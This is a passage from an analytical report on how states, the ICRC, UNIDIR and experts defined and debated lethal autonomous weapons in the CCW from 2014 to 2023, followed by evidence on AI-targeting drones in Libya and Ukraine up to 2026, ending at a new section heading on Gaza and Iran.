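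The ICRC reasoned, as Boulanin and Verbruggen later did, that autonomy is a feature of particular tasks, not of a whole weapon. Autonomous navigation raises few questions under international humanitarian law, but autonomous targeting raises many because attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Switzerland went further in a working paper for the April 2016 meeting. Its working definition covers weapons that carry out "tasks governed by IHL in partial or full replacement of a human in ...", particularly in targeting. Because partial replacement is enough, a weapon might qualify by taking over a single step.

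This approach lets negotiators learn from weapons already in use. In 2014, most weapons that selected their own targets defended a fixed site or a ship, fired at objects rather than people, and operated in places with few civilians. The ICRC suggested that studying these weapons more closely could show how much autonomy people accept, and under what conditions. If a definition excludes them, negotiators cannot draw on the only practical experience available.

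The drawback of this definition is that it is very broad. It includes missile defences that hardly anyone wants to abolish, so a treaty that used it would need another rule to separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones. A government that owns such defences might also fear that agreeing to the definition would be a first step towards losing them.

### Three weapons compared

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that protects a ship against missiles, aircraft and fast boats. The US Navy has used it since 1980. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at targets by itself, because an incoming missile may leave a sailor no time to react. The crew can still switch it off. The Harpy, the loitering weapon that hunts radars, dives on a target that no person has chosen. In the third case, a pilot flies a drone by video, chooses a truck and locks on to it. In the last seconds the drone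 steers itself into the truck, even if the radio link fails.

The table gives each weapon's status, and what a ban on everything in the category would remove.

| Definition | Phalanx | Harpy | Piloted drone with final homing | What a ban would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, "autonomous" | Yes, as human-supervised | Yes | No, semi-autonomous | Automatic missile defences and radar-hunting loitering weapons |
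| Human Rights Watch, "fully autonomous" | Only if supervision is too limited to matter | Yes | No | The Harpy, and defences whose operators cannot really intervene |
| UK, "higher level intent" | No | No | No | No weapon in service |
| ICRC, critical functions | Yes | Yes | No, unless it can pick another target | Much the same as the US category, plus many homing missiles |
| Switzerland, tasks under IHL | Yes | Yes | Arguably | The ICRC category, and perhaps weapons that take over only the final step |

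Only Human Rights Watch wrote its definition as the terms of a ban. The Pentagon wanted a rule for approving weapons, and the ICRC wanted to define a subject for discussion.

Only the British definition of an autonomous weapon excludes the Harpy. The Harpy follows simple instructions, so under that definition it is an automated weapon, although it kills without any person having chosen the target. Under the US definition, it falls in the category that needs the most senior approval to use lethal force. Just Security is slightly more cautious and calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

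The American and ICRC definitions sound alike but classify some homing missiles differently. These missiles fly to a set location, then switch on their own radar and search for a target. The ICRC counted them among weapons with a degree of autonomy in selecting targets. The Pentagon treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the missile's view when it starts searching. The classifications differ because the Pentagon considers what the users intend, while the ICRC considers what the missile can do.

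The homing drone is the hardest of the three to classify. Under the directive, a weapon may guide itself to a target as long as a person selected that target, and the ICRC likewise excluded munitions that could attack only a preselected object. But if the drone loses the truck behind a building and locks on to another one, it has made a selection. Just Security describes a larger version of the problem, in which a commander sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. The Swiss wording might cover even the simple case, since nobody can call off the attack once the link has gone, and IHL requires attackers to call off an unlawful attack.

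The convention's term, LAWS, makes defining these weapons harder still, because the L stands for "lethal" and a Phalanx usually fires at missiles. UNIDIR questioned whether lethality was a helpful limit, since a machine might also decide by itself to fire rubber bullets at a crowd.

### What the experts of March 2014 thought feasible

The ICRC held its first expert meeting in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014, seven weeks before the CCW's. Government experts from 21 states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and the United Kingdom, met 13 independent specialists in robotics, law and ethics. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the summary of the discussion names no speakers. Several speakers also published summaries of their talks under their own names.

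Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, spoke about civilian robots. He wrote that science fiction leads people to attribute human abilities to robots, and that the science needed to give them those abilities did not yet exist. Participants heard that robots did best at single, simple tasks in predictable places. They perceived little of their surroundings, adapted badly to surprises and usually could not recover from a failure by trying something else. Giving them more freedom to decide would make them less predictable.

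The speakers applied these limits to weapons. Engineers had no standard method for testing autonomous systems, and the ICRC added in its background paper for the meeting that they could test only a tiny fraction of the situations a weapon might meet. Everyone who spoke about the law agreed that the judgements it requires would be extremely hard to program. The ICRC summed up by saying that software could not make these judgements with current technology and was unlikely to in the foreseeable future.

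One speaker said that a developer could already build a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, if its users would accept a high rate of failures and accidents. This separated two questions that delegates tended to treat as one: whether a weapon can choose targets at all, and whether it can choose them lawfully. The obstacles the experts listed applied mostly to the second question, so they would restrain only an army that cared about accuracy or the law. Participants worried that someone might use such weapons in places they were not fit for.

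The experts agreed that a machine that set its own course of action, made complex decisions and adapted to its surroundings was not conceivable with the technology of 2014, but they disagreed about the future. Some thought that such machines were inevitable and might one day outperform people at complex tasks. Two speakers, assuming that the technology might one day comply with IHL, listed its advantages: a machine would feel no fear or hatred, could take extra precautions because it need not protect itself, and would record what it did. Others doubted that machines would ever be capable of the judgements IHL requires, and several replied that remote-controlled weapons could offer many of the same advantages with a person still in charge. One expert thought that greater autonomy would require more human supervision, because it would make weapons less predictable.

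The ICRC report states that weapons with significant autonomy in their critical functions were "already in use", but that highly sophisticated "fully autonomous" weapons did not yet exist. Both statements are correct under their own definitions of an autonomous weapon. A delegate could accurately quote the first to argue that the matter was urgent, or the second to argue that it was premature.

### UNIDIR's case against starting with a definition

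UNIDIR held its own three-day meeting in the same month, with experts in human rights, artificial intelligence, military strategy and other fields. The Netherlands and Switzerland funded the project and later helped pay for the SIPRI study. The resulting eleven-page paper, *Framing Discussions*, advises governments not to start by trying to agree on thresholds of autonomy.

UNIDIR gave several reasons. States, manufacturers and experts placed the same weapon at different points between remote control and full autonomy. Reports disagreed, for instance, about whether a person approved every shot fired by C-RAM, a gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Users could also switch autonomy on for one function and off for another. A definition based on technical features would be easy to get around later if states adopted it too early. Much of the literature added to the confusion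 by using the present tense for systems that did not exist.

It proposed that governments ask "Autonomous in relation to what function?" and then look at circumstances such as how far the weapon may travel, how varied its actions can be, how good its sensors are, and whether it sets its own goals or receives them. Automatic missile defences had been in service for over thirty years without much debate because they fired at objects, defended a position and worked in uncluttered surroundings. People would probably judge the same degree of autonomy quite differently in a city full of civilians.

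UNIDIR also wanted delegates to spend less time on forecasts. Experts disagreed considerably about the state of artificial intelligence and about when armies would use it in weapons, so the paper suggested asking whether we would want a weapon to do something if it were able to. This was a sensible way to keep the talks from depending on predictions, because a government could answer without knowing when such a weapon might exist. The dispute over timing remained, however, since a state that saw no such weapon coming could still see no need to answer.

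The paper emphasizes functions, as the ICRC does, and the two did not arrive at this emphasis independently. UNIDIR cited the ICRC's term "critical functions", and Christof Heyns, the UN investigator of unlawful killings, took part in both meetings. The advice delegates received in 2014 came from a small group of people who were talking to one another.

### The informal meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016

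The CCW held its first informal meeting from 13 to 16 May 2014, chaired by the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel. The ICRC, which had published the summary of its March meeting four days earlier, presented it to the delegates. The programme (CCW, 2014) set aside the first afternoon for technology, when speakers were to explain how autonomy differs from automaticity and what levels of autonomy and predictability exist in robotics. Raja Chatila, a roboticist at the CNRS, France's national research centre, opened with a talk on the concept of autonomy, and Scharre was also among the opening speakers. The CCW thus began its technical discussion with the question on which the British definition depended, and which the ICRC and UNIDIR had just advised against making central.

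At the same meeting, Sharkey debated Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist. Both had spoken in March. Arkin works on software that would keep a weapon from making unlawful attacks, and argues that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers. Sharkey doubts that machines can make the necessary distinctions and wants people to supervise every attack. Delegates who hoped specialists would tell them what was possible heard conflicting views.

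SIPRI recorded that France and the United States told the meeting it was too early to formulate a definition. The idea with the most support, the need to keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack, did not require one. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* describes it as the main common ground. Reaching Critical Will is an advocacy group that favours the idea, but it cites the chair's own report, which records that many delegations called it useful. UNIDIR had recommended it as an approach that people without technical training could discuss, but had also pointed out that its meaning was not settled. The meeting adopted no formal conclusions. The chair circulated a four-page summary, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014).

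Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the next meeting, from 13 to 17 April 2015, and asked ambassadors from eight countries to lead sessions on technical, legal and wider questions (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015). The speakers on technology included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who thought autonomous weapons were much closer than many delegates assumed. The ICRC gave a fuller version of its definition, in which to "select" a target meant to search for, detect, identify or track it, and to "attack" meant to intercept it, use force against it, or neutralize, damage or destroy it. Under this definition, software that only finds and follows targets performs part of a critical function, even if a person fires the weapon.

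In March 2016 the ICRC held its second expert meeting, in Versoix, near Geneva, and used "critical functions" in the title of the published report. The CCW's members met again from 11 to 15 April, with Biontino chairing again. This time, according to UNODA, they agreed by consensus on recommendations to that year's Review Conference. There were also more definitions by then. In addition to the Swiss paper, members had one from the Holy See that combined the degree and duration of human supervision, the predictability of the robot and the nature of its surroundings. The United States explained that its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances in which a weapon operates.

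The members' mandate had referred to "emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS since 2013, before any of the technical panels met. A government that wanted to keep the Phalanx or the Harpy out of the talks could therefore point out that neither was an emerging technology, without relying on any of the definitions.

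## 2017 to 2023: how states used the technical briefings

In November 2017 the GGE's first chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave delegates a three-page paper of questions about the technology, its military effects, and the law and ethics of its use. Some called for political judgement more than engineering, such as whether LAWS would make governments more willing to use force, or to use it covertly. Bode and Huelss (2017) addressed these in *The Implications of Emerging Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They used the example of armed drones, which had already led some states to stretch the legal meaning of an "imminent" attack, and expected more autonomous weapons to stretch it further. Gill also invited engineers and computer scientists to brief the delegates. Over the next six years, the main groups of states each built a case on claims about the technology.

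### The expert panels of 2017 and 2018

Six people from industry and universities spoke on the first afternoon. According to Ray Acheson's report for Reaching Critical Will, *Confronting reality* (2017), Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex predicted that even in fifty years no robot would be a moral being, so responsibility would always rest with people. Gary Marcus of New York University said that AI could tell objects apart when it had plenty of data, but coped badly with unusual situations and lacked common sense. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, said that engineers can debug ordinary software with a series of tests, while software that learns is much harder to check.

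Stuart Russell, who had also addressed the 2015 meeting, said that nobody should doubt that autonomous weapons could be built, only that they could be made to comply with IHL. Russia then argued that deployment was still too far away. The panelists replied that crude weapons that attack everyone in one category of people were ready, and that only weapons that could follow the law were far off. An expert had made much the same distinction in private at the 2014 Red Cross meeting, but this time the experts were answering a government that relied on the opposite view.

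Sweden asked whether anyone could verify a ban. Russell and Marcus thought that inspectors could with the help of industry, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both expected misuse to be harder to prove once armies had the weapons, since someone could override the software and change the mission. Acheson records no estimate of how many violations such checks would catch, the kind of number that had dominated the test ban talks.

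Acheson (2017) noted in *Losing control* that the experts on the next day's military panel were more enthusiastic about LAWS. One said that the weapons would cause less harm to civilians, and Wareham records that Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned this. Delegates could therefore find an expert to quote for either position.

In April 2018 Gill put more specific questions to five new experts. He asked which technologies would reach the battlefield early, whether a complete loss of human control could ever be acceptable, and whether the technology limited how much control people could have. The GGE's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records their answers.

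Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who taught at Duke University, expected groups of vehicles that share information and identify targets by computer vision within 5 to 15 years. She worried that nobody knew how to certify such systems. But because people are slow to perceive and react, she thought LAWS would be far more discriminating than soldiers if engineers solved the existing problems with machine perception. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, who directed a Russian robotics institute, was also favourable and said that operators' mistakes caused 10 per cent of all losses of unmanned systems. He cited the P-700 Granit, an anti-ship missile from the 1980s, as evidence that machines could coordinate an attack effectively. His example conflicted awkwardly with Russia's position at the same session that LAWS did not exist.

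Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described how civilian engineers were moving from hand-written rules to machine learning. She worried that nobody could see how the resulting programs reached their decisions, and suggested that armies might combine the two methods. Anthony Gillespie, a former British defence scientist, proposed setting a test of success for each of a machine's tasks, probably based on the military's rules of engagement, so that it would stay within limits people had set.

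Delegates asked how often such systems made errors, whether existing technology could tell combatants from civilians, and whether a weapon that kept learning would need a new legal review before each use. The summary does not record an error rate.

Delegations also presented two real systems. One, a defensive weapon already in service against rockets, artillery and mortar shells, needs a high level of automation to react in time. The other, an underwater vessel under development, would compare sonar signals with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian vessel. Both are meant for settings where targets are fairly easy to tell apart, so neither showed how a machine would perform in a town.

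At a SIPRI side event the same week, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the conditions its engineers planned for, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), he thought that perfect predictability was impossible and that armies should therefore test extensively and train their operators well.

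### Russia's argument that the weapons did not exist

Days before the 2017 session, Russia submitted a paper that called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion. Defense One (2017), an American news site, described the paper as a lawyerly attempt to undermine progress towards a ban. It also reported that Russia had announced it would not follow any international ban, moratorium or regulation.

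Russia (2018) made the argument most fully in April 2018. It complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", because no LAWS were in operation and states did not agree on what the term meant. It wanted to exclude all drones and existing weapons with a high degree of automation, arguing that these systems outperformed people in some conditions and selected targets well enough to comply with IHL. It opposed defining LAWS by the functions of identifying targets and ordering a strike, since "in this case we would have to include" weapons that armies already had. Under these limits, the GGE could discuss only a general idea of future weapons with advanced AI.

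The argument is circular, since Russia kept every existing weapon out of the category and then opposed regulating the category because it was empty. Russia also wanted a definition to describe the conditions in which states would produce, test and use LAWS, which nobody can do for a weapon that does not exist. The Russian defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon system covered some unmanned equipment under remote control but excluded munitions, and therefore loitering weapons like the Harpy.

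Russia had a better point about human control. It doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how much control was "significant", and in 2018 nobody had a measurable standard. Russia concluded that each state should choose its own methods of control, although states could also have tried to write a standard together.

### China's five characteristics

China agreed that LAWS needed a treaty, but it proposed a definition that no existing weapon meets. In a paper for the April 2018 session, it listed five characteristics, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces: a payload big enough to kill, no human intervention during the entire task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, killing regardless of conditions or targets, and "evolution". Evolution means the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

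A weapon must have all five characteristics to count. The table applies them to two weapons from the previous section and to an ordinary landmine.

| Characteristic | Landmine | Harpy | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention during the task | Yes, once laid | Yes, after launch | No, the crew supervises |
| No way to stop it | Yes, unless it deactivates itself | Arguably, though it usually destroys itself if it finds no target | No |
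| Kills regardless of target | Yes | No, it attacks radars | No |
| Learns and expands its abilities | No | No | No |

The landmine comes closest to meeting the definition, and falls outside it only because it does not learn. A modern weapon that uses machine learning would probably fall outside it too, because engineers can train its software beforehand and leave it unchanged in combat. An army also has little reason to buy a weapon that it cannot stop and that attacks regardless of the target. A manufacturer could exclude a weapon with all five characteristics from the definition by adding an off switch.

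So China could support a ban without giving anything up. In April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed it among 26 states that wanted one. Four years later China (2022) divided the weapons into "unacceptable" ones, with the five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones, which must be secure, reliable, manageable and in line with international law. It suggested that states follow the example of the blinding laser protocol for the unacceptable kind. China described the list as "not limited to" the five, but if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition makes the ban narrower.

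### The American case for autonomy

The United States did not want a definition. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), it argued that advances in engineering would soon make any description based on particular technology obsolete, and it advised against specifying levels of autonomy or types of machine reasoning. It pointed out that the law regulates how people use a rocket, not whether the rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, and argued that the algorithm a weapon runs should not matter either. This is a strong objection to the Chinese and British definitions, which depend on what the machine's software can do, but a much weaker one to the Pentagon's own definition, reproduced in the paper, which depends on what the operator does.

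The United States also argued that autonomy could save civilians. At the 2017 session, according to Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, it and Israel both spoke of benefits such as less collateral damage. In April 2018 it set out the case in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which drew on existing military practice. In September 2020, in the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), it proposed that the GGE catalogue examples of five kinds:

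- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better estimates of an attack's likely effects
- automatic identification, selection and engagement of targets, for more speed, precision and accuracy
- less need to fire immediately in self-defence

Only the fourth item necessarily involves a machine choosing what to attack. A government could accept the other four and still want to ban weapons that select their own targets. Whether the fourth item is true depends on error rates in realistic conditions, and delegates had asked for those rates in 2018. Cummings had made the same claim, but on the condition that machine perception improved.

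In its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States openly listed ways it wanted commanders to remain able to use autonomous functions, including attacks on specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

### The case for a ban

States that wanted a ban responded to the claim that LAWS did not exist. Chile told the 2017 session that if there were no such weapons, states should not mind prohibiting them. Cuba appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against a serious risk before they are certain of it. Panama cited the blinding laser protocol as a precedent. According to Acheson, Egypt added that states had started work on that protocol without a prior definition. Israel thought it was too early even to define LAWS, while Britain thought it was too early to ban them without a definition. Acheson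 called this a catch-22 in a forum that decides by consensus.

Many of these states also made their own claims about what was technically feasible. Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan said that autonomous weapons could not possibly comply with IHL, and Austria could not imagine algorithms, even with deep learning, handling the complexity that the law requires. The 2017 panel supported them, though only for the technology of the time. But a ban justified by what machines cannot do becomes harder to defend as machines improve.

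Better software would not weaken other arguments for a ban. Morocco said that letting machines decide over life and death crosses a fundamental moral line, and Costa Rica appealed to human dignity. Russell told the panel that complying with IHL would not be enough. But a government that did not share these moral views had no technical reason to adopt them.

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that would ensure human control over the critical functions.

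### Four approaches to characterization

The group did not choose among these positions. Its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists four ways to characterize LAWS. In the CCW, "characterizing" these weapons means describing them without a legal definition.

The separative approach sorts characteristics into those that matter to the CCW and those that do not. For example, delegates might set aside a drone's ability to land by itself and keep its ability to choose a target. The cumulative approach collects every proposed characteristic in a master list, including range, targeting performance and reliability, and then tests each against technical, legal or security criteria. The accountability approach focuses on which decisions people hand over to a machine, in what circumstances, and who answers for them, rather than on levels of autonomy. The purpose-oriented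 approach starts with the consequences that states want to prevent or encourage. Some delegations defended it by saying policy should drive definitions, "not the other way around".

The choice affects how much technical advice negotiators need. The cumulative approach depends heavily on engineers and needs revising when the technology changes. Under the accountability approach, negotiators need engineers mainly to explain what an operator can know and do. The report leans towards accountability, calling a focus on the human element necessary and warning that technical characteristics alone may be insufficient because the technology is evolving rapidly.

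The wording changed between the April summary and the final report. The April summary says that purely technical criteria "were not sufficient" for a characterization, while the final report says that they "may not be". The April summary requires the weapon itself to "possess the capability of distinction and proportionality", while the final report requires states to show that people can use the weapon in accordance with IHL. The final report also adds Russia's argument, attributed to some delegations, that the key obstacles were the absence of working samples and of a common understanding on a definition.

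France and Germany had suggested a permanent body of technical experts within the CCW, but Cuba and Brazil objected to its limited membership. In April 2018 some delegations again suggested that such experts could give early warning of new developments. The group's report encourages states to include more specialists in their own delegations, which favours governments that can afford to send them.

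### The eleven guiding principles

The same report contains ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 the group added an eleventh, on how people and machines interact, and the CCW's members endorsed the full list that November. In summary, the principles are:

1. IHL applies fully to LAWS.
2. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.
3. Interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of LAWS complies with international law.
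4. States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of command.
5. States must review whether new weapons are lawful.
6. Developers should consider physical security, hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.
7. Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL.
9. Policy should not treat the machines as if they were human.
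10. Policy should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

None of the guiding principles adopted in 2019 names a specific technology or defines LAWS, so advances in engineering cannot make them obsolete. They also add no new prohibitions to existing law. States that wanted human control could cite the second and third principles, and the United States based its 2020 proposal for a catalogue of benefits on the eighth. The group had discussed black-box systems and unpredictability, but the principles do not specify how predictable a weapon must be.

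### What the reviews of 2018 to 2020 recommended

During this period, the research institutes moved from explaining AI to proposing limits on its use. UNIDIR warned in its 2018 primer on AI for CCW delegates, as Marcus had, that AI performs poorly in unfamiliar conditions. It also distinguished AI from autonomy, because a simple weapon that follows fixed rules can select targets without AI. A treaty covering only AI would therefore miss some autonomous weapons.

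iPRAW, the panel that Germany funded, included robotics engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* describes its third report, which treats autonomy as a question of which functions people delegate to a machine. Its fifth report, *Focus on Human Control*, appeared in August 2019. There the panel argued that control depends on two things. Engineers must design the weapon so that people can understand and direct it, and in combat its operators must understand the situation and have a way to intervene. It thought that no single level of control would suit every weapon and battlefield. This favoured a general duty of human control over a list of forbidden machines.

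That same month the ICRC published a paper on the technical aspects of human control. It drew lessons from civilian robotics, where operators supervise a machine, can switch it off, and restrict what it does, where and when. The ICRC found that machine learning makes such control harder, and that a weapon that kept learning during use would be unpredictable by design. It proposed restricting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, as well as requiring supervision.

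SIPRI and the ICRC turned this into a practical scheme in June 2020 with their joint report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Frank Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) lists among the sources on human control. The report, by Boulanin and three co-authors, starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. It proposes reducing this uncertainty through limits on the weapon (such as its types of target, area and operating time), limits on its surroundings (such as keeping civilians away), and rules on supervision and intervention. Negotiators could agree on such limits without first agreeing on what AI would be able to do in ten years.

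UNIDIR's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, by Arthur Holland Michel, followed in September 2020. It distinguishes predictability (how well people can anticipate what a system will do) from understandability (how well they can grasp why it does it). A system can have one without the other. Even a reliable weapon will meet conditions that nobody anticipated, so testing reduces unpredictability but doesn't remove it. How predictable and understandable a weapon needs to be depends on its task and surroundings, which is a reason to set standards for testing and training instead of one threshold for all weapons.

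These papers largely agree, but they are not independent of one another. SIPRI's Boulanin moderated the 2018 side event at which an ICRC lawyer, Netta Goussac, spoke, and both helped write the 2020 report. None of the papers gave the error rates that delegates had requested.

### Failure in 2021

The members had asked the group to work out recommendations for the Review Conference of December 2021. The group's 2020 round of work ended in April 2021 without an agreed report, and Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) quotes the chair as saying "it was not possible" to reach one. The chair's summary suggested several points for agreement, including that a human operator or commander would exercise judgement over the context of an attack, partly through constraints on the weapon and on how its users set it up. This point is close to the SIPRI and ICRC scheme.

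The group met three more times that year, the last from 2 to 8 December. According to Digital Watch, states still disagreed on whether to seek a binding treaty, a political declaration, a clearer account of existing law, or nothing further. The technical discussion could not settle this, because a government could accept every finding about unpredictable software and still hold that IHL already prohibited its unlawful use.

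The Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December. It decided that the group should continue its work (GGE, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022) but did not start negotiations on a treaty.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended new binding rules. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody could sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would limit the types of target, duration, area and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision. Under this approach, states would not have to choose between banning a broad category of weapons, including ships' missile defences, and leaving the whole category unregulated.

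UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) collects plans that several governments put forward in 2022, including a draft sixth protocol to the CCW and papers from China, Russia and a group of seven European states. The European group, which included France, Germany and the Netherlands, wanted to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. China also divided weapons into two categories, "unacceptable" and "acceptable", but its "unacceptable" category covered hardly any weapons. States could therefore support the same structure while disagreeing about which weapons it would ban.

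The group met in March and May 2023 and agreed on a report that follows this pattern. Under the report, states must not deploy a weapon based on these technologies if it cannot comply with international law. For other weapons, they should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately. The prohibition restates existing law, since no state may lawfully use a weapon that cannot comply with it. The limits on target, time and scope go further because they cover how commanders should use an otherwise lawful weapon, but the report gives no figures for any of them.

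## 2020 to 2026: capability claims checked against events

By the time the GGE agreed on its report in May 2023, soldiers in Libya may already have sent an autonomous weapon after retreating troops. Over the next three years, Russia and Ukraine fitted attack drones with machine vision. The early results were poor, but they later fitted it to thousands of drones. Enough has now happened to check what experts, campaigners and governments have claimed since 2012.

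### One paragraph about Libya

The Turkish state-owned company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives on its target. Nearly every account of its use in Libya goes back to one paragraph in United Nations (2021), a 548-page report by a panel of experts who were looking for breaches of the arms embargo.

The panel described an offensive that the UN-recognised government in Tripoli announced on 27 March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. Turkey supported the government with warships, air defences, advisers and drones. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering weapons, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data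 connectivity between the operator and the munition".

The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 hit anything, since ordinary armed drones with pilots could have carried out every strike. The panel did not explain in that paragraph how it knew what the weapons' users had programmed them to do. It also did not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2. The "significant casualties" in the next paragraph are Pantsir air defence systems, which are vehicles. Turkey, the government most likely to know more, either ignored the panel's questions about weapons shipments or answered them without detail.

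Journalists were mostly careful with the Libya claim. The New York Times hedged in its headline, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) includes the words "if confirmed" in its first lines. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was less careful. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* presented the use of autonomous weapons as an established fact. It also quoted the panel with an ellipsis in place of the reference to ordinary armed drones, so the quotation no longer gave them as an alternative. ICRC's case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's passage for comparison. STM's chief executive said later in 2021 that the drone could not attack until an operator gave the order.

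The report is fair evidence that a Turkish weapon with an autonomous attack mode was present in a war by 2020, but poor evidence that the weapon chose and killed people there. As with the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh, the modes a weapon has do not show which one its crew used.

### Drones that finish their own attacks in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is much stronger. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the camera, so jamming the radio link is an effective defence. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote that he ended up "a bit disillusioned", and jamming was one of his complaints. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, quotes him to show how quickly things then changed.

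Machine vision gets around jamming because the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot at the end of its flight. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) includes a ministry account of how this works in long-range drones. On the way, software works out the drone's position without GPS by comparing the roads, rivers and contours in the camera's view with stored satellite images. For the final approach, control passes from the pilot to the onboard computer, whose software looks for military equipment in the live video and corrects the drone's course. The automatic part of an attack is often short. *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) puts it at the last several hundred metres.

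Early versions of AI targeting worked badly. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in mid-2025 by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes a January 2024 video in which a Russian Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both struggled to get drones with machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and instead expanded their use of drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped poorly with vehicles moving over rough ground.

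According to Axe, short-range FPV drones began using AI targeting on a large scale in 2025. In the spring of 2026, winged drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys within about 150 miles of the front. Ukraine builds millions of FPV drones a year and tens of thousands of these longer-range ones.

The best single figure concerns the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. In September 2026, a defence source confirmed that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of them at targets inside Russia in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). This is one source, on the side that has reason to make the weapon sound good, but a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass much the same thing about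 the drones' autonomy. The Russian source said that most of them flew to their targets along programmed routes, and that operators kept active control of some that were aimed at high-value targets.

*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports an estimate by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, that drones carry out about 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. This larger figure is less useful because it covers all drones, including those a pilot steers all the way to impact.

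None of these figures shows how often the software chose the target. "AI guidance and targeting" could mean that a pilot picks out a van on a screen and the drone completes the attack, which the Pentagon would class as semi-autonomous, or that the drone finds the van itself. Janes, the defence publisher that Rozouvan writes for, lists the Hornet as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously, so it can probably be used either way. In early 2025, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the American think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), found that AI in Ukraine typically handled single functions, not the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

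The balance may have shifted since then. *Found, Struck, Now Without an Operator*, a Radio Liberty report by Martyshchenko, quotes a Ukrainian who says the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away when the pilot cannot see it at all. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes both sides as racing towards full autonomy. In October 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as the following year, which implies that people were still leading them.

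### Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

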